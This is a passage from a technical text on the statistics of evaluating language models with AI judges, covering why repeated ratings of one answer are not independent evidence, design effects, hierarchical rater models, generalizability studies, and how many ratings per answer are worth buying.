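This rule does not hold for a judge that explains its rating before giving it, so the analyst has to estimate a separate noise level, and possibly a separate shift in the mean, for each temperature. In the sycophancy study, a straight line between the average standard deviations at T = 0 and T = 1 predicts 0.54 at T = 0.5, close to the measured 0.59. Many programs model the logarithm of the standard deviation instead, and a straight line through the logarithms predicts only 0.27. With only a few temperature settings, estimating a separate noise level for each is safer than fitting either line.

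An ordinary temperature covariate affects only the mean rating. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) fitted a mixed model to ratings of statements by three small language models at T = 0.1 and T = 1. The mixed model has an effect for each combination of language model and temperature, and random intercepts for statements, simulations and replications. The study concluded that responses to identical prompts were effectively deterministic, but its temperature terms could not have shown greater scatter at T = 1. Detecting this would require a separate variance for each temperature.

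### What repeats in published models

The word "repeated" covers different things in this literature, and only some of the models contain replicas.

Maia Polo and colleagues come close to the scheme of one answer with many ratings. For three of their judges, they sampled 50 replies per answer, each with a new explanation, and kept answers with at least 25 usable ratings. They place each answer on a hidden scale by minimizing the absolute differences between the observed and fitted shares of replies in each category, so an answer with 25 usable replies counts as much as one with 50. They also derive their confidence intervals by assuming that the number of replies per answer grows faster than the number of answers. With 50 replies per answer and up to 2,780 answers, the data are far from that limit, and the intervals may leave out some rater noise. They wanted to predict human ratings from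 the judge's ratings, so they do not rank candidates.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, sample the candidate's answer repeatedly at T = 1. They give each item's pass rate a beta prior, a distribution over values between 0 and 1. After r passes in n runs, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r). With the prior Beta(0.5, 0.5), four passes in five runs give Beta(4.5, 1.5), with a mean of 0.75. This update requires no simulation, but the items share no information. Kher and colleagues note that if the judge is also random, the pass rate describes the candidate and the judge together, and they leave separating the two to others.

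*Skewed Score* also includes repeated answers, in a simulated example where two candidates answer each of four items 25 times and every grader scores every answer. The model has terms for grader, candidate, item and the combination of grader and item, but none for the individual answer. If an answer were poor, two graders would both give it low marks, but the model would treat their shared deviation as independent noise.

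In the judge-aware ranking models, the repeated unit is a pair of candidates. Xu and colleagues use benchmark comparisons on different prompts, which the likelihood adds up into one count per judge and pair. Yu and colleagues prove that their intervals become accurate as comparisons accumulate for a fixed panel of judges, and they suggest collecting them "across prompts, random seeds, or judging instances". Changing only the judge's seed repeats a comparison of the same two answers, rather than adding new answers as a new prompt does. The theory treats both as independent comparisons because the model has no term for the particular pair of answers.

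| Model | What repeats | Number of repeats | Likelihood or fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messing | The rating | 8 per answer, wording, temperature and judge | Normal |
| *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* | The verdict, in a newly ordered batch | 200 per proposal and judge | Logistic |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | The judge's explanation and rating | 50 per answer for three judges | Ordered logit, fitted to category shares |
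| Choi and colleagues | The rating, under reworded instructions | 4 per answer and judge | Graded response |
| Kher and colleagues | The candidate's answer | Varies by item | Binomial |
| Dubois and colleagues | The candidate's answer (simulated) | 25 per item and candidate | Ordered logit |
| Xu and colleagues, Yu and colleagues | The comparison of two candidates | Varies by judge and pair | Bradley–Terry with judge terms |

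## Why replicas are not independent evidence

The latent models in the previous section give each answer its own effect, u_mi, which all K ratings of that answer share. The main mistake in applying these models is leaving this term out. The software still runs and the ability estimates may look reasonable, but their intervals are too narrow, and every extra replica narrows them further.

Suppose a candidate writes an unusually good answer to one item, perhaps because its training data contained a similar question, and the judge rates that answer 9, 9, 8, 9 and 9. The five ratings are strong evidence that this judge values this answer at about 9, but much weaker evidence about the candidate's other answers. An analysis without an answer effect would count the ratings as if they came from five separate good answers.

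### The design effect

The earlier example had 100 items with five replicas each, and a variance of 1 between answers and 0.5 from rater noise. Treating the 500 ratings as independent gave a standard error of 0.055 instead of 0.105.

The gap comes from the covariance between ratings of the same answer. A single rating has variance s² = s_u² + s_e², here 1.5. Two ratings of one answer share u, so their covariance is s_u². The intraclass correlation (ICC) expresses this covariance as a share of the total variance:

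ICC = s_u² / (s_u² + s_e²) = 1/1.5 = 0.67

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. For K ratings of one answer, that means K variances of s² and K(K − 1) covariances of ICC × s². Dividing by K² gives the variance of their mean:

Var(mean of K ratings) = (s²/K) × [1 + (K − 1) × ICC]

Without the bracketed term, this is the formula for independent ratings. The bracketed term is the design effect, here 1 + 4 × 0.667 = 3.67. It multiplies the variance, so the standard error grows by a factor of √3.67 = 1.91, from 0.055 to 0.105. The 500 ratings give about the same precision as 500/3.67 = 136 independent ones.

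The idea comes from survey research, where interviewing ten people in one neighbourhood tells you less about a city than interviewing ten spread across it. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Kish's 1965 work on surveys and applies it to language models that classify several texts written by each author.

The error grows with K. The last column below shows how often a nominal 95% interval would contain the true score if the analyst used the false standard error.

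| K | Design effect | False standard error | Correct standard error | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.122 | 0.122 | 95% |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.087 | 0.112 | 87% |
| 5 | 3.67 | 0.055 | 0.105 | 69% |
| 10 | 7.00 | 0.039 | 0.102 | 54% |
| 100 | 67.00 | 0.012 | 0.100 | 19% |
| No limit | No limit | 0 | 0.100 | 0% |

As the evaluator collects more ratings per answer, the standard error that wrongly treats them as independent falls toward zero, while the correct one levels off at 0.100. However many ratings an answer receives, together they carry no more information than 1/ICC = 1.5 independent ratings.

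The design effect is smaller for the gap between two candidates that answer the same items. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, therefore calculates the ICC from paired differences. In the earlier paired comparison, the item variance was 0.4 and the noise variance was 1, so the ICC is 0.4/1.4 = 0.29 and the design effect at K = 5 is 2.14. Treating the replicas as independent gives a standard error of 0.053 for the gap, but the correct value is 0.077.

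If every answer has the same number of ratings, pooling the ratings leaves each candidate's mean unchanged and distorts only the uncertainty. With unequal numbers, it also distorts the mean. Suppose nine answers each get a single rating of 6, and an evaluator double-checks the tenth by having the judge rate it 11 times, getting a 9 each time. The pooled mean is 7.65. Averaging within answers first gives 6.3. A model with an answer effect, using the variances above, gives 6.41, because it gives slightly more weight to the tenth answer's mean rating than to each of the other ratings.

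### How strongly a judge's replicas correlate

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured this correlation in seven open-weight judges with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each judge rated each answer to a reasoning question ten times at T = 0.7, deciding whether it matched a reference answer. Combining the seven judges with three versions of the instructions and two sets of questions gave 42 settings.

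On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ICC was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For Qwen3-1.7B, the judge with the least correlated ratings under the benchmark's own instructions, going from ten ratings to twenty would raise the equivalent number of independent ratings only from 1.81 to 1.89. Across all the settings, a standard error that assumed independence was typically 2.7 times too small.

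Zhang and Martinez calculated these correlations separately for right and wrong answers, so, unlike the 0.67 in the example, they do not include the effect of differences in correctness. They mainly reflect the judge's tendency to repeat the same verdict, right or wrong, about a particular answer. The replicas are therefore dependent even after one knows whether the answer is correct.

Ignoring this dependence biased the estimates as well as narrowing the intervals. Zhang and Martinez fitted a latent model meant to infer, without human labels, which answers are correct and how often the judge errs. Its standard form assumes that a judge's verdicts are independent once the correct label is fixed. But a judge that repeats itself usually accepts an answer in all ten ratings or in none. If the verdicts were independent, such unanimous counts would indicate that the judge rarely errs. The model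 underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, and its 95% intervals for the rate of accepting wrong answers never contained the value calculated from human labels.

Giving each answer its own probability of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution, fixed much of the problem. On the balanced set, the new intervals for that rate contained the human-label value in 90% of settings and were about twelve times wider. But when replicas almost always agree, adding more provides almost no information about whether the judge is right. In simulations with ten ratings per answer and an ICC of 0.9, even the corrected model's intervals for the total error rate contained the true value only 36% of the time.

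Different judges are not fully independent of one another either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes.

### The many-facet model and its critics

Educational researchers ran into the same problem when computer imaging made it practical for six or more examiners to mark one student's work. They often analysed these marks with the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre had introduced in 1989. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses the same model to separate the quality of AI outputs from the habits of the people who rate them.

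The usual likelihood for this model multiplies one probability for every combination of student, item and examiner. That is correct only if the marks are independent once ability, difficulty and severity are fixed. Two examiners' marks for the same essay violate this assumption, because both examiners respond to the same weak argument or lucky choice of example.

*The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* (Patz, Junker and colleagues, 2002) describes how, as the number of examiners per item grows, the many-facet model appears to measure ability with unlimited precision, even though the student answers no more items. Patz and Junker had argued this in the 1990s, and Mariano proved it in 2002. In simulations by Donoghue and Hombo, using just two examiners per item made the standard errors too small.

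In his reply, *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, Linacre argues that whether more ratings add information about a student depends on the raters' role. If raters are independent experts, each with a distinct view of the true rating, they have the same status as test items, and each additional expert adds information. If they are "human scoring machines", all expected to give the one true rating, more ratings add none. Linacre places real examiners somewhere in between, where extra ratings help to establish the true rating of a piece of work but add no other information about the performance.

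The argument for independent experts applies to some extent to a panel of different judges, but very little to replicas, which come from one judge with one set of instructions. Replicas help estimate this judge's average rating of the answer, but they still leave only one answer from which to estimate the candidate's ability on other items.

### The rater bundle model

*The Rater Bundle Model* (Wilson and Hoskens, 2001) proposed the more direct fix of modeling the extra agreement between ratings of the same work. A bundle is the set of ratings that one piece of work receives.

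Suppose two examiners would each pass an essay with probability 0.7, given the student's ability and the examiners' severity. If their decisions were independent, both would pass it with probability 0.49. If both actually pass such essays 60% of the time, the model must include an interaction term for that pair to account for the excess. Agreement explained by this term no longer counts as evidence about ability.

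Molenaar, Uluman and colleagues (2021), in *The Hierarchical Rater Thresholds Model for Multiple Raters and Multiple Items*, note that the number of interaction terms soon makes the bundle model impractical to fit. Five raters form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. Replicas are interchangeable, so every pair could share one term, which could avoid part of this problem. But the model still provides no estimate of the answer's quality, which an evaluator may want.

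### The hierarchical rater model

Patz, Junker, Johnson and Mariano instead added the missing layer between ability and ratings. In their hierarchical rater model, the student's ability and the item's difficulty first produce an ideal rating ξ (xi), the category that an unbiased and perfectly consistent examiner would choose. This step can use the same adjacent-category Rasch formula as before, but with no examiner in it. Each examiner then reports the ideal rating with some error:

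P(y = k | ξ) ∝ exp(−(k − ξ − φ_j)² / (2ψ_j²))

Here φ_j is examiner j's bias, which is negative for a strict examiner, and ψ_j is the examiner's inconsistency. The symbol ∝ means that the values for all categories must be rescaled to add up to one.

Suppose the ideal rating is 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the examiner has no bias. With ψ = 0.4, the examiner reports a 4 with probability 0.92. With ψ = 0.72, the probability of a 4 falls to 0.56, and the probabilities of a 3 and a 5 are 0.21 each. Patz and colleagues found values of ψ close to both of these among examiners who marked a mathematics test in Florida.

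The likelihood for one answer adds up the possible ideal ratings:

L(θ) = Σ_ξ P(ξ | θ) × Π_k P(y_k | ξ)

The replicas appear only in the product on the right, where they help to identify ξ. Once ξ is identified, the evidence about θ is P(ξ | θ), the same as from one perfectly marked answer. More replicas can therefore improve precision only up to a limit. Mariano proved that under this model the standard error of ability can never be smaller than it would be if the ideal ratings were known.

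With the cutpoints from the earlier worked example, suppose the item has average difficulty and the candidate's ability is either 0 or 2. The probability of a rating of 4 is 0.222 if the ability is 0 and 0.462 if it is 2, so one such rating favours an ability of 2 by a factor of 2.1. If the judge gives the same answer ten 4s, a model that assumes independence raises this factor to the tenth power and favours an ability of 2 by more than 1,500 to 1. If those probabilities instead describe the ideal rating, the factor settles at 2.1 as the ratings accumulate. Multiplying across the five replicas was correct in the earlier example because η described the answer, but it is wrong for θ, which describes the candidate.

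### Evidence from simulated and real examinations

Patz and colleagues compared the many-facet and hierarchical models on simulated marks from three examiners for 500 students on five items. They reported intervals for five students across the range of ability. The hierarchical intervals contained all five true abilities, but the many-facet intervals missed those of the weakest and strongest students. For the middle student, the many-facet interval was 1.26 units wide and the hierarchical one 2.18. The models' slightly different ability scales explain only a small part of that gap. The data were simulated from the hierarchical model, so the comparison covers only cases where that model's assumptions hold and can't establish how common those cases are.

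The Florida data are a harder test, with up to six marks for each answer by 557 students. The table shows the average width of the 95% interval for ability across the five students whose results Patz and colleagues published.

| Items | Marks per answer | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.47 |
| 11 | 2 | 1.71 |
| 11 | 6 | 1.69 |

Adding eight items narrowed the intervals by almost a third, while tripling the number of marks barely changed them. One student's interval even widened, from 1.26 to 1.50. Patz and colleagues suggest that the additional examiners, who worked under different arrangements, may have disagreed with the original ones about this student's work.

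The hierarchical model also fitted the Florida data much better. Its Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, was 35,198, compared with 55,667 for the many-facet model. Lower is better, and a difference of 10 counts as strong evidence. But the hierarchical model also allows some examiners to be less consistent than others, so dependence between marks may not explain the whole improvement.

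A second rating can still be useful. In simulations by Song, LeBeau and Lee (2022), two ratings per answer gave more accurate ability estimates than one, and the hierarchical model consistently outperformed a standard model without a rater layer.

### Adapting the hierarchical model to judges

The hierarchical model assumes that ratings are independent once the ideal rating ξ is fixed. This is plausible for examiners who mark separately, but not for several judges that each produce replicas. If three judges rate an answer ten times each, the model treats the 30 ratings as independent evidence about ξ. But ten of them may share one judge's misreading, in which case the model understates the uncertainty in ξ and repeats the original mistake one layer down. The analyst can add a layer for each judge's reading of the answer, as the term v_mij does in the linear model.

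Patz and colleagues describe the ideal rating as essentially a consensus among the examiners. When every rating comes from the same judge, the ideal rating is just that judge's usual rating.

The answer effect u_mi plays the same role as ξ on a continuous scale and is usually easier to fit. Molenaar and colleagues warn that a separate latent variable for every item makes estimation slow, and their data had only ten items, whereas a benchmark can need thousands of answer effects. In the linear model, software can handle the normally distributed answer effects with formulas instead of simulation.

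### Which sources of variation a design can separate

An analyst can include an answer effect only if the data can distinguish it from rater noise. Suppose a candidate's ability and an item's difficulty predict a rating of 7 for the candidate's answer, but the judge gives it an 8. The extra point could come from the quality of the answer or from rater noise. With only one rating per answer, the analyst can estimate only the sum of the two variances, however many answers there are.

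Two replicas per cell are enough to separate the cell effect from the rating noise, which has variance s_e². Subtracting one rating from the other cancels everything they share, including the answer effect, so the variance of the difference is 2s_e². The covariance between the two ratings, after allowing for ability and difficulty, estimates the variance of the cell effect. If the noise is similar across cells, the analyst can estimate s_e² from second ratings of a random subset.

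The ambiguity can mislead an analyst who plans the next evaluation from single ratings. AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026) is part of a software package that estimates these variance components. When each cell has one observation, the code marks the noise as unidentifiable, sets it to zero and assigns the whole variance to the cell effect. If the true cell variance were 1 and the noise variance 0.5, it would report a cell variance of about 1.5. Its planning function would then predict that the standard error for 100 items stays at 0.122 regardless of the number of replicas, although five replicas would lower it to 0.105.

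Replicas can't separate the two parts of the cell effect, which are the candidate's lasting strength on an item (statisticians call this a candidate-item interaction) and the luck of one answer. Separating them requires regenerations. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, recommends repeated trials to separate the interaction from noise, but its trials are new responses from the candidate. If a noisy judge scores each response once, the noise in that analysis includes both answer luck and rater noise.

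A design with at least two answers per cell and two ratings per answer can estimate all three sources. Suppose that, after allowing for ability and difficulty, the analyst finds the following:

| Quantity | Value | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of a single rating | 1.5 | Interaction, answer luck and rater noise |
| Covariance of two ratings of the same answer | 1.0 | Interaction and answer luck |
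| Covariance of ratings of two answers to the same item | 0.7 | Interaction |

Subtracting each row from the one above gives 0.5 for rater noise and 0.3 for answer luck, which leaves 0.7 for the interaction. Without regenerations, the analyst would know only that the interaction and answer luck add up to 1.0. That total is enough to compute a correct standard error when each item has one answer, but not to estimate how much new answers to the same items would reduce that error.

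These components still include the judge's stable errors. In Zhu (2026), *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against ten-point checklists and got 4.7% of the individual verdicts wrong. KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free ones. With one judge and one wording, errors that recur across an answer's checklist look like differences between answers. Separating the two requires correct labels or a change of judge or wording.

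### Testing whether a model counts replicas twice

An analyst can test a fitted model by checking whether the interval for ability keeps shrinking as K rises. If the evaluator has collected ten replicas per answer, the analyst fits the same model to one, two, five and all ten of them. In the running example, the correct interval at K = 10 is 84% as wide as at K = 1, and it would not fall below 82% however large K became. A model that assumes independence gives an interval at K = 10 that is only 32% as wide as at K = 1. For ordinal models, the analyst should divide each width by the spread of the estimated abilities, because the units can change between fits.

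Adding replicas can legitimately narrow the interval, especially when rater noise is large. With an answer variance of 0.2 and a rater noise variance of 1.3, the correct interval at K = 10 is less than half as wide as at K = 1. The analyst should therefore compare the standard error with its floor, s_u/√n, which is √(0.2/100) = 0.045 in this example. A standard error below the floor means that the model treats replicas as new items.

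In a quicker test that needs no further judge calls, the analyst copies the existing data so that every rating appears ten times, then refits the model. The copies contain no new information, so the interval should stay about the same. A linear model with an answer effect passes, because the average rating of each answer and the spread between answers do not change. Without that effect, the interval shrinks by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

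Resampling gives an independent estimate of the correct width. The analyst repeatedly draws 100 items at random, with replacement, from the benchmark's 100, keeping all of each item's ratings together. The spread of a candidate's score across these draws estimates its standard error. Drawing individual ratings instead would reproduce the false value of 0.055. If several items share a passage or a checklist, the analyst should draw the whole group, as Zhu did with answers to the same question.

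## How large rater noise is, and how many replicas to buy

Adding replicas cannot reduce a candidate's standard error below a floor set by the variation between answers. Whether more replicas are worth the money depends on how large rater noise is and on what else the money could buy, such as more items, another judge or another wording of the judge's instructions.

### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers use generalizability theory to make such choices. In this theory, a facet is anything the evaluator could reasonably have chosen differently, such as the items, judges or wordings. A generalizability study, or G-study, collects ratings under many combinations of facets and estimates a variance component for each facet and interaction. A decision study, or D-study, then uses these components to project the error of untried designs. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale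 Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applies the method to scores that seven language models and two human raters gave to 120 texts by learners of Chinese.

A D-study divides each component by the number of independent draws that the average covers. For n items, W wordings, J judges and K replicas, the variance of the average rating is

Var(mean) = s_i²/n + s_w²/W + s_j²/J + s_iw²/(nW) + s_ij²/(nJ) + s_wj²/(WJ) + s_c²/(nWJ) + s_e²/(nWJK)

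This is Messing's formula without its temperature terms. The first three components measure differences between items, wordings and judges. The next three are interactions; for example, s_ij² is large if the judges disagree about which items have good answers. The cell error s_c² is specific to one combination of item, wording and judge and stays the same in every replica, while s_e² is rater noise. K appears only in the last term, so extra replicas reduce only rater noise, which extra items, wordings and judges also reduce.

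The example in Kishore's tutorial uses simulated data, so its numbers illustrate the method and don't describe any real judge. Three judges use a scale from 0 to 5 to rate 120 requests written by learners of English, under four wordings with five replicas each, for 7,200 ratings in total. The aim is to rank the texts, so only components that can change their order count as error. The table shows how three designs reduce these components.

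| Component | One rating | Five replicas | Two wordings × two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text × wording | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.026 |
| Text × judge | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.077 |
| Text × wording × judge | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.018 |
| Rater noise | 0.108 | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| Total error | 0.386 | 0.300 | 0.148 |
| Coefficient | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The generalizability coefficient in the last row is the share of the variance in the averaged ratings that comes from real differences between the texts. These differences have a variance of 1.089, so one rating per text gives 1.089/(1.089 + 0.386) = 0.74. Five replicas raise the coefficient to 0.78, and an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.80. Four ratings spread over two wordings and two judges raise it to 0.88, with one fewer call than the five replicas.

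Comparing only replicas would have made the ratings look much more reliable. For any one judge and wording, the five replicas had a Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, between 0.91 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha is this high because a judge that differs from the other judges about a text differs in the same way in every replica.

The coefficient also depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. With four wordings and three judges, it is 0.93 if the scores are meant to hold for other competent judges as well. It rises to 0.98 if the scores only have to represent these three judges' opinion, because disagreements among them then no longer count as error.

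### Measurements on real benchmarks

Messing's safety study is a G-study of real judges. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, judges' disagreements about particular answers for 16.7%, and their different reactions to the wordings for 12.4%. Together these three components made up 73% of the variance, and between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge. Differences between items in the same hazard category accounted for another 20.8%, and every other component, including temperature, was below 5%.

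Rater noise contributed less than 0.5%, but this figure describes an average over 50,760 calls. That design divides the noise variance by 360 compared with one call per answer, but divides the variance between judges only by three. The figure therefore doesn't show that rater noise is negligible in a small study.

Messing's D-study provides more useful evidence, because it projects the standard errors of 360 designs. The baseline is 141 items, each with one wording, one judge and one rating. Using three wordings and three judges, still without replicas, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight replicas would cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the baseline cost. At the baseline cost, using fewer items and more judges would lower the standard error by 9%.

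Zhu and colleagues measured a larger effect of judge choice in their 20,000 MT-Bench scores. For GPT-5.2 as a candidate, the variance components were 0.634 for items, 0.076 for regenerated answers, 0.339 for judges and 0.564 for the residual. Judge choice therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variance of a single score. Averaging over 80 items divides the other three components by 80, to a total of 0.016, but the judge component stays at 0.339 if one judge rates everything. Judge choice then accounts for more than 95% of the variance of GPT-5.2's benchmark score, and more than 94% for every candidate.

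That percentage overstates the effect on the ranking, because it includes severity that shifts all candidates equally. Based on the published table of mean scores for each candidate and judge, about 60% of the judge variance is severity that all five candidates share. The other 40%, a variance of about 0.21, can change their order and is still about nine times as large as the variance from items, answers and the residual combined, which averages 0.023 across the candidates.

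The residual ranges from 0.56 to 1.49 across the candidates, but it is only an upper limit on rater noise. Each judge rated each answer once, so the residual also includes the judges' stable biases on particular items and answers.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, did collect replicas, with nine judges rating each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The answers came from 42 candidates, made up of 14 models with three sets of instructions each. The items came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and a set Anand selected for its ability to separate candidates. The study contains about 350,000 ratings.

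Messing's formula describes the error of an average safety rating, whereas Anand's describes the error that matters when comparing candidates. Differences between items or judges that affect every candidate equally drop out, and only interactions with the candidate and rater noise remain:

s_mi²/n + s_mj²/J + s_mij²/(nJ) + s_e²/(nJK)

The subscript m stands for the candidate model. With 30 MT-Bench items, one judge and one rating per answer, Anand's published figures imply that rater noise made up only 5% to 10% of this error variance. Unlimited replicas would therefore have lowered the standard error by about 5% at most. More than half of the error variance came from s_mj², the judges' disagreements about which candidates are better.

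With one judge, adding items or replicas does not reduce s_mj², so even with unlimited items the coefficient cannot exceed s_m²/(s_m² + s_mj²), where s_m² is the variance of real differences between candidates. On MT-Bench, this ceiling was 0.60 across all nine judges. It was 0.80 across the six current judges, a set that leaves out a deliberately weak judge, an old model, and a duplicate of another judge reached through a different provider.

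With pairwise verdicts, the ceiling for a single judge rose to 0.986 because four judges agreed so closely about the candidates. They compared each candidate's answers with those of a fixed baseline, in both orders. The final analysis included only 11 candidates, but the lower end of the interval was still 0.934. The number of items was then the main limit. The argument for adding judges is therefore much stronger for absolute scores than for pairwise verdicts.

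Anand ran all judges at one temperature, so the estimate of rater noise applies only to that temperature. In the sycophancy study described earlier, the noise variance almost tripled between T = 0.5 and T = 1.

### When every call costs the same

Anand also searched for the design with the smallest error for a given number of judge calls. On MT-Bench, the best design used 30 items and four judges at 120 calls, 60 items and six judges at 360 calls, and 108 items and ten judges at 1,080 calls. At every budget, the best design had each judge rate each item once.

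This last result follows from the formula, so it holds for any data. With C = nJK total calls, the noise term is s_e²/C no matter how the evaluator divides the calls. The other terms shrink only when n or J grows. Setting K = 1 leaves the most calls for items and judges, so it is best as long as more items or judges are available and new answers are free.

Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about using a panel of judges. Their method, CyclicJudge, rotates the judges so that each rates an equal share of the answers and their average offsets cancel. It costs no more than using one judge. If the benchmark has one answer per item, the first judge rates the first item in a shuffled list, the second judge rates the second, and so on.

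The table compares four ways to spend five judge calls per item. Here s_a² is the variance between regenerated answers, s_j² the variance between judges and s_r² the residual. The variances in the table leave out the item component, which is the same in every row, and are multiplied by 400, the total number of calls, to make them easier to read. Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew subsets of their data, and the last column shows how often the top candidate in a subset differed from the full panel's choice.

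| Allocation | Variance × 400 | Value for Llama 3.3 70B | Different winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge rates five answers per item | s_a² + s_r² + 400s_j² | 202.6 | 51% |
| A random judge rates each of five answers | s_a² + s_r² + s_j² | 1.9 | 33% |
| All five judges rate one answer | 5s_a² + s_r² | 2.3 | 27% |
| Five judges in rotation rate five answers | s_a² + s_r² | 1.4 | 20% |

The comparison counts only judge calls, but it should also include the cost of producing answers. Having all five judges rate the same answer requires one answer per item, while rotation requires five. If the candidate is an agent that works for an hour on each task, the four extra answers may cost far more than all the ratings.

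### The best number of ratings per answer

Suppose an answer costs c_g to produce and c_r to rate once. With n items, one answer per item and K ratings per answer, the total cost is

C = n(c_g + Kc_r)

As before, s_u² is the variance between answers and s_e² the rater noise, so the variance of the candidate's score is (s_u² + s_e²/K)/n. Replacing n with C/(c_g + Kc_r) gives

Var(mean score) = (s_u² + s_e²/K)(c_g + Kc_r)/C

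Multiplying out the brackets produces two terms that depend on K. The term Ks_u²c_r grows with K, because money spent on replicas is no longer available for items. The term s_e²c_g/K shrinks, because replicas reduce the noise in answers that the evaluator has already paid for. The sum is smallest where the two terms are equal:

K* = √((c_g/c_r) × (s_e²/s_u²))

Replicas are worth buying when answers are expensive compared with ratings, or when rater noise is large compared with the variation between answers. The number of ratings worth buying per answer grows with the square root of the answer's cost, so an answer that costs 100 times as much justifies only ten times as many ratings.

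In the running example, the variances are s_u² = 1 and s_e² = 0.5. In the cheap case, a chatbot's answer and a rating cost $0.01 each, and the budget is $10. The formula gives K* = √0.5 = 0.71, so the evaluator should buy one rating per answer. In the expensive case, an agent run costs $5, a rating costs $0.05, and the budget is $500. The formula then gives K* = √(100 × 0.5) = 7.1.

| K | Items, cheap case | Standard error | Items, expensive case | Standard error |
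|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.055 | 99 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 250 | 0.068 | 97 | 0.110 |
| 7 | 125 | 0.093 | 93 | 0.107 |
| 20 | 47 | 0.148 | 83 | 0.111 |

In the cheap case, seven ratings per answer raise the standard error by about 70%, because the evaluator can afford only a quarter as many items. In the expensive case, they lower it by 13%, but the evaluator can afford six fewer agent runs. A rough estimate of K* is good enough, because the standard error changes little near its minimum and three ratings achieve most of the reduction.

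A provider's pricing can shift the result slightly towards more ratings. If the provider charges only once for reading the item and the answer, as in Lail and Markham's study, that cost doesn't depend on K and belongs in c_g. The cost of writing a new item, divided by the number of candidates that will answer it, belongs there for the same reason.

#### Comparing candidates

To compare two candidates, the evaluator should use the variances of the gap between them. In the earlier paired example, these were 0.4 for the items and 1 for rater noise. The ratio s_e²/s_u² rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and K* more than doubles, to 1.6 in the cheap case and 15.8 in the expensive one. In the cheap case, two ratings per answer are now slightly better than one. More replicas can therefore be worthwhile in a benchmark meant to rank similar candidates than in one that reports a single candidate's score.

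#### When items run out

The formula assumes that the evaluator can always add items. If the benchmark has a fixed set and every item is already in use, the alternatives are rating the same answers again or asking the candidate for new ones. The previous section split the variance of a rating into 0.7 for the candidate's lasting strengths and weaknesses on particular items, 0.3 for the luck of one answer and 0.5 for rater noise. With m answers per item and K ratings of each, the variance of the score over 100 items is

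(0.7 + 0.3/m + 0.5/(mK))/100

Rating one answer five times gives a standard error of 0.105, as before, while rating five answers once each gives 0.093. New answers reduce both the rater noise and the luck in which answer the model happened to produce, so they are the better choice if they cost little.

Neither option reduces the 0.7, so the best number of ratings per answer now depends on the 0.3 instead of the full variance between answers. That number is √((c_g/c_r) × (0.5/0.3)), which is 1.3 in the cheap case and 12.9 in the expensive one. If the evaluator can't get new answers, for example because the company has withdrawn the candidate model, further ratings are the only way to reduce the error.

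Messing tested a similar choice on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that needs no judge. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as an allocation guided by a pilot study. The guided allocation first added questions and, once all 200 were in use, added new wordings. A third strategy asked as many questions as possible once each, but its error stopped falling when the questions ran out and was about twice that of the guided allocation at the largest budgets. The repeated calls were new answers, so the experiment supports adding items first but doesn't measure the value of judge replicas.

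#### Ratings need not come from one judge

The derivation of K* doesn't require all K* ratings to come from the same judge. If K* is 7 and the evaluator trusts several judges, two or three ratings from each of three judges remove about as much rater noise as seven replicas from one judge. They also average out part of the disagreement between judges, which was a larger problem than rater noise in the studies by Messing, Zhu and colleagues, and Anand.

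The judges have to be different models. When Anand used the same model through two providers, the disagreement between the two versions was only 1.4% to 5.0% of that between distinct current models. Buying all the ratings from one judge makes sense if the benchmark's rules require that judge, or if the alternatives are clearly less accurate.

The formula also applies only to averages. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) points out that variance components alone don't determine the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how often the verdicts split evenly and whether they lean towards the correct answer.

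### Estimating the components in a pilot

An evaluator needs some replicas to find out whether more are worthwhile. As the previous section noted, rating a random subset of answers twice is enough to estimate s_e². If the noise is roughly normal, a pilot with 100 answers rated twice gives an estimate with a relative standard error of √(2/100), or 14%. K* depends on the square root of s_e², so the resulting error in K* is about 7%.

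Differences between judges are much harder to measure in a pilot than rater noise. In Kishore's simulated data, the 95% interval for rater noise ran from 0.104 to 0.112, while the interval for the variance in judges' severity ran from 0.020 to 4.136. The first estimate rests on thousands of repeated ratings and the second on only three judges. A pilot may therefore give a precise estimate of how much replicas would help but only a rough one of how much another judge would. Messing recommends including a broad set of plausible judges and varying only factors that will vary in the real evaluation.

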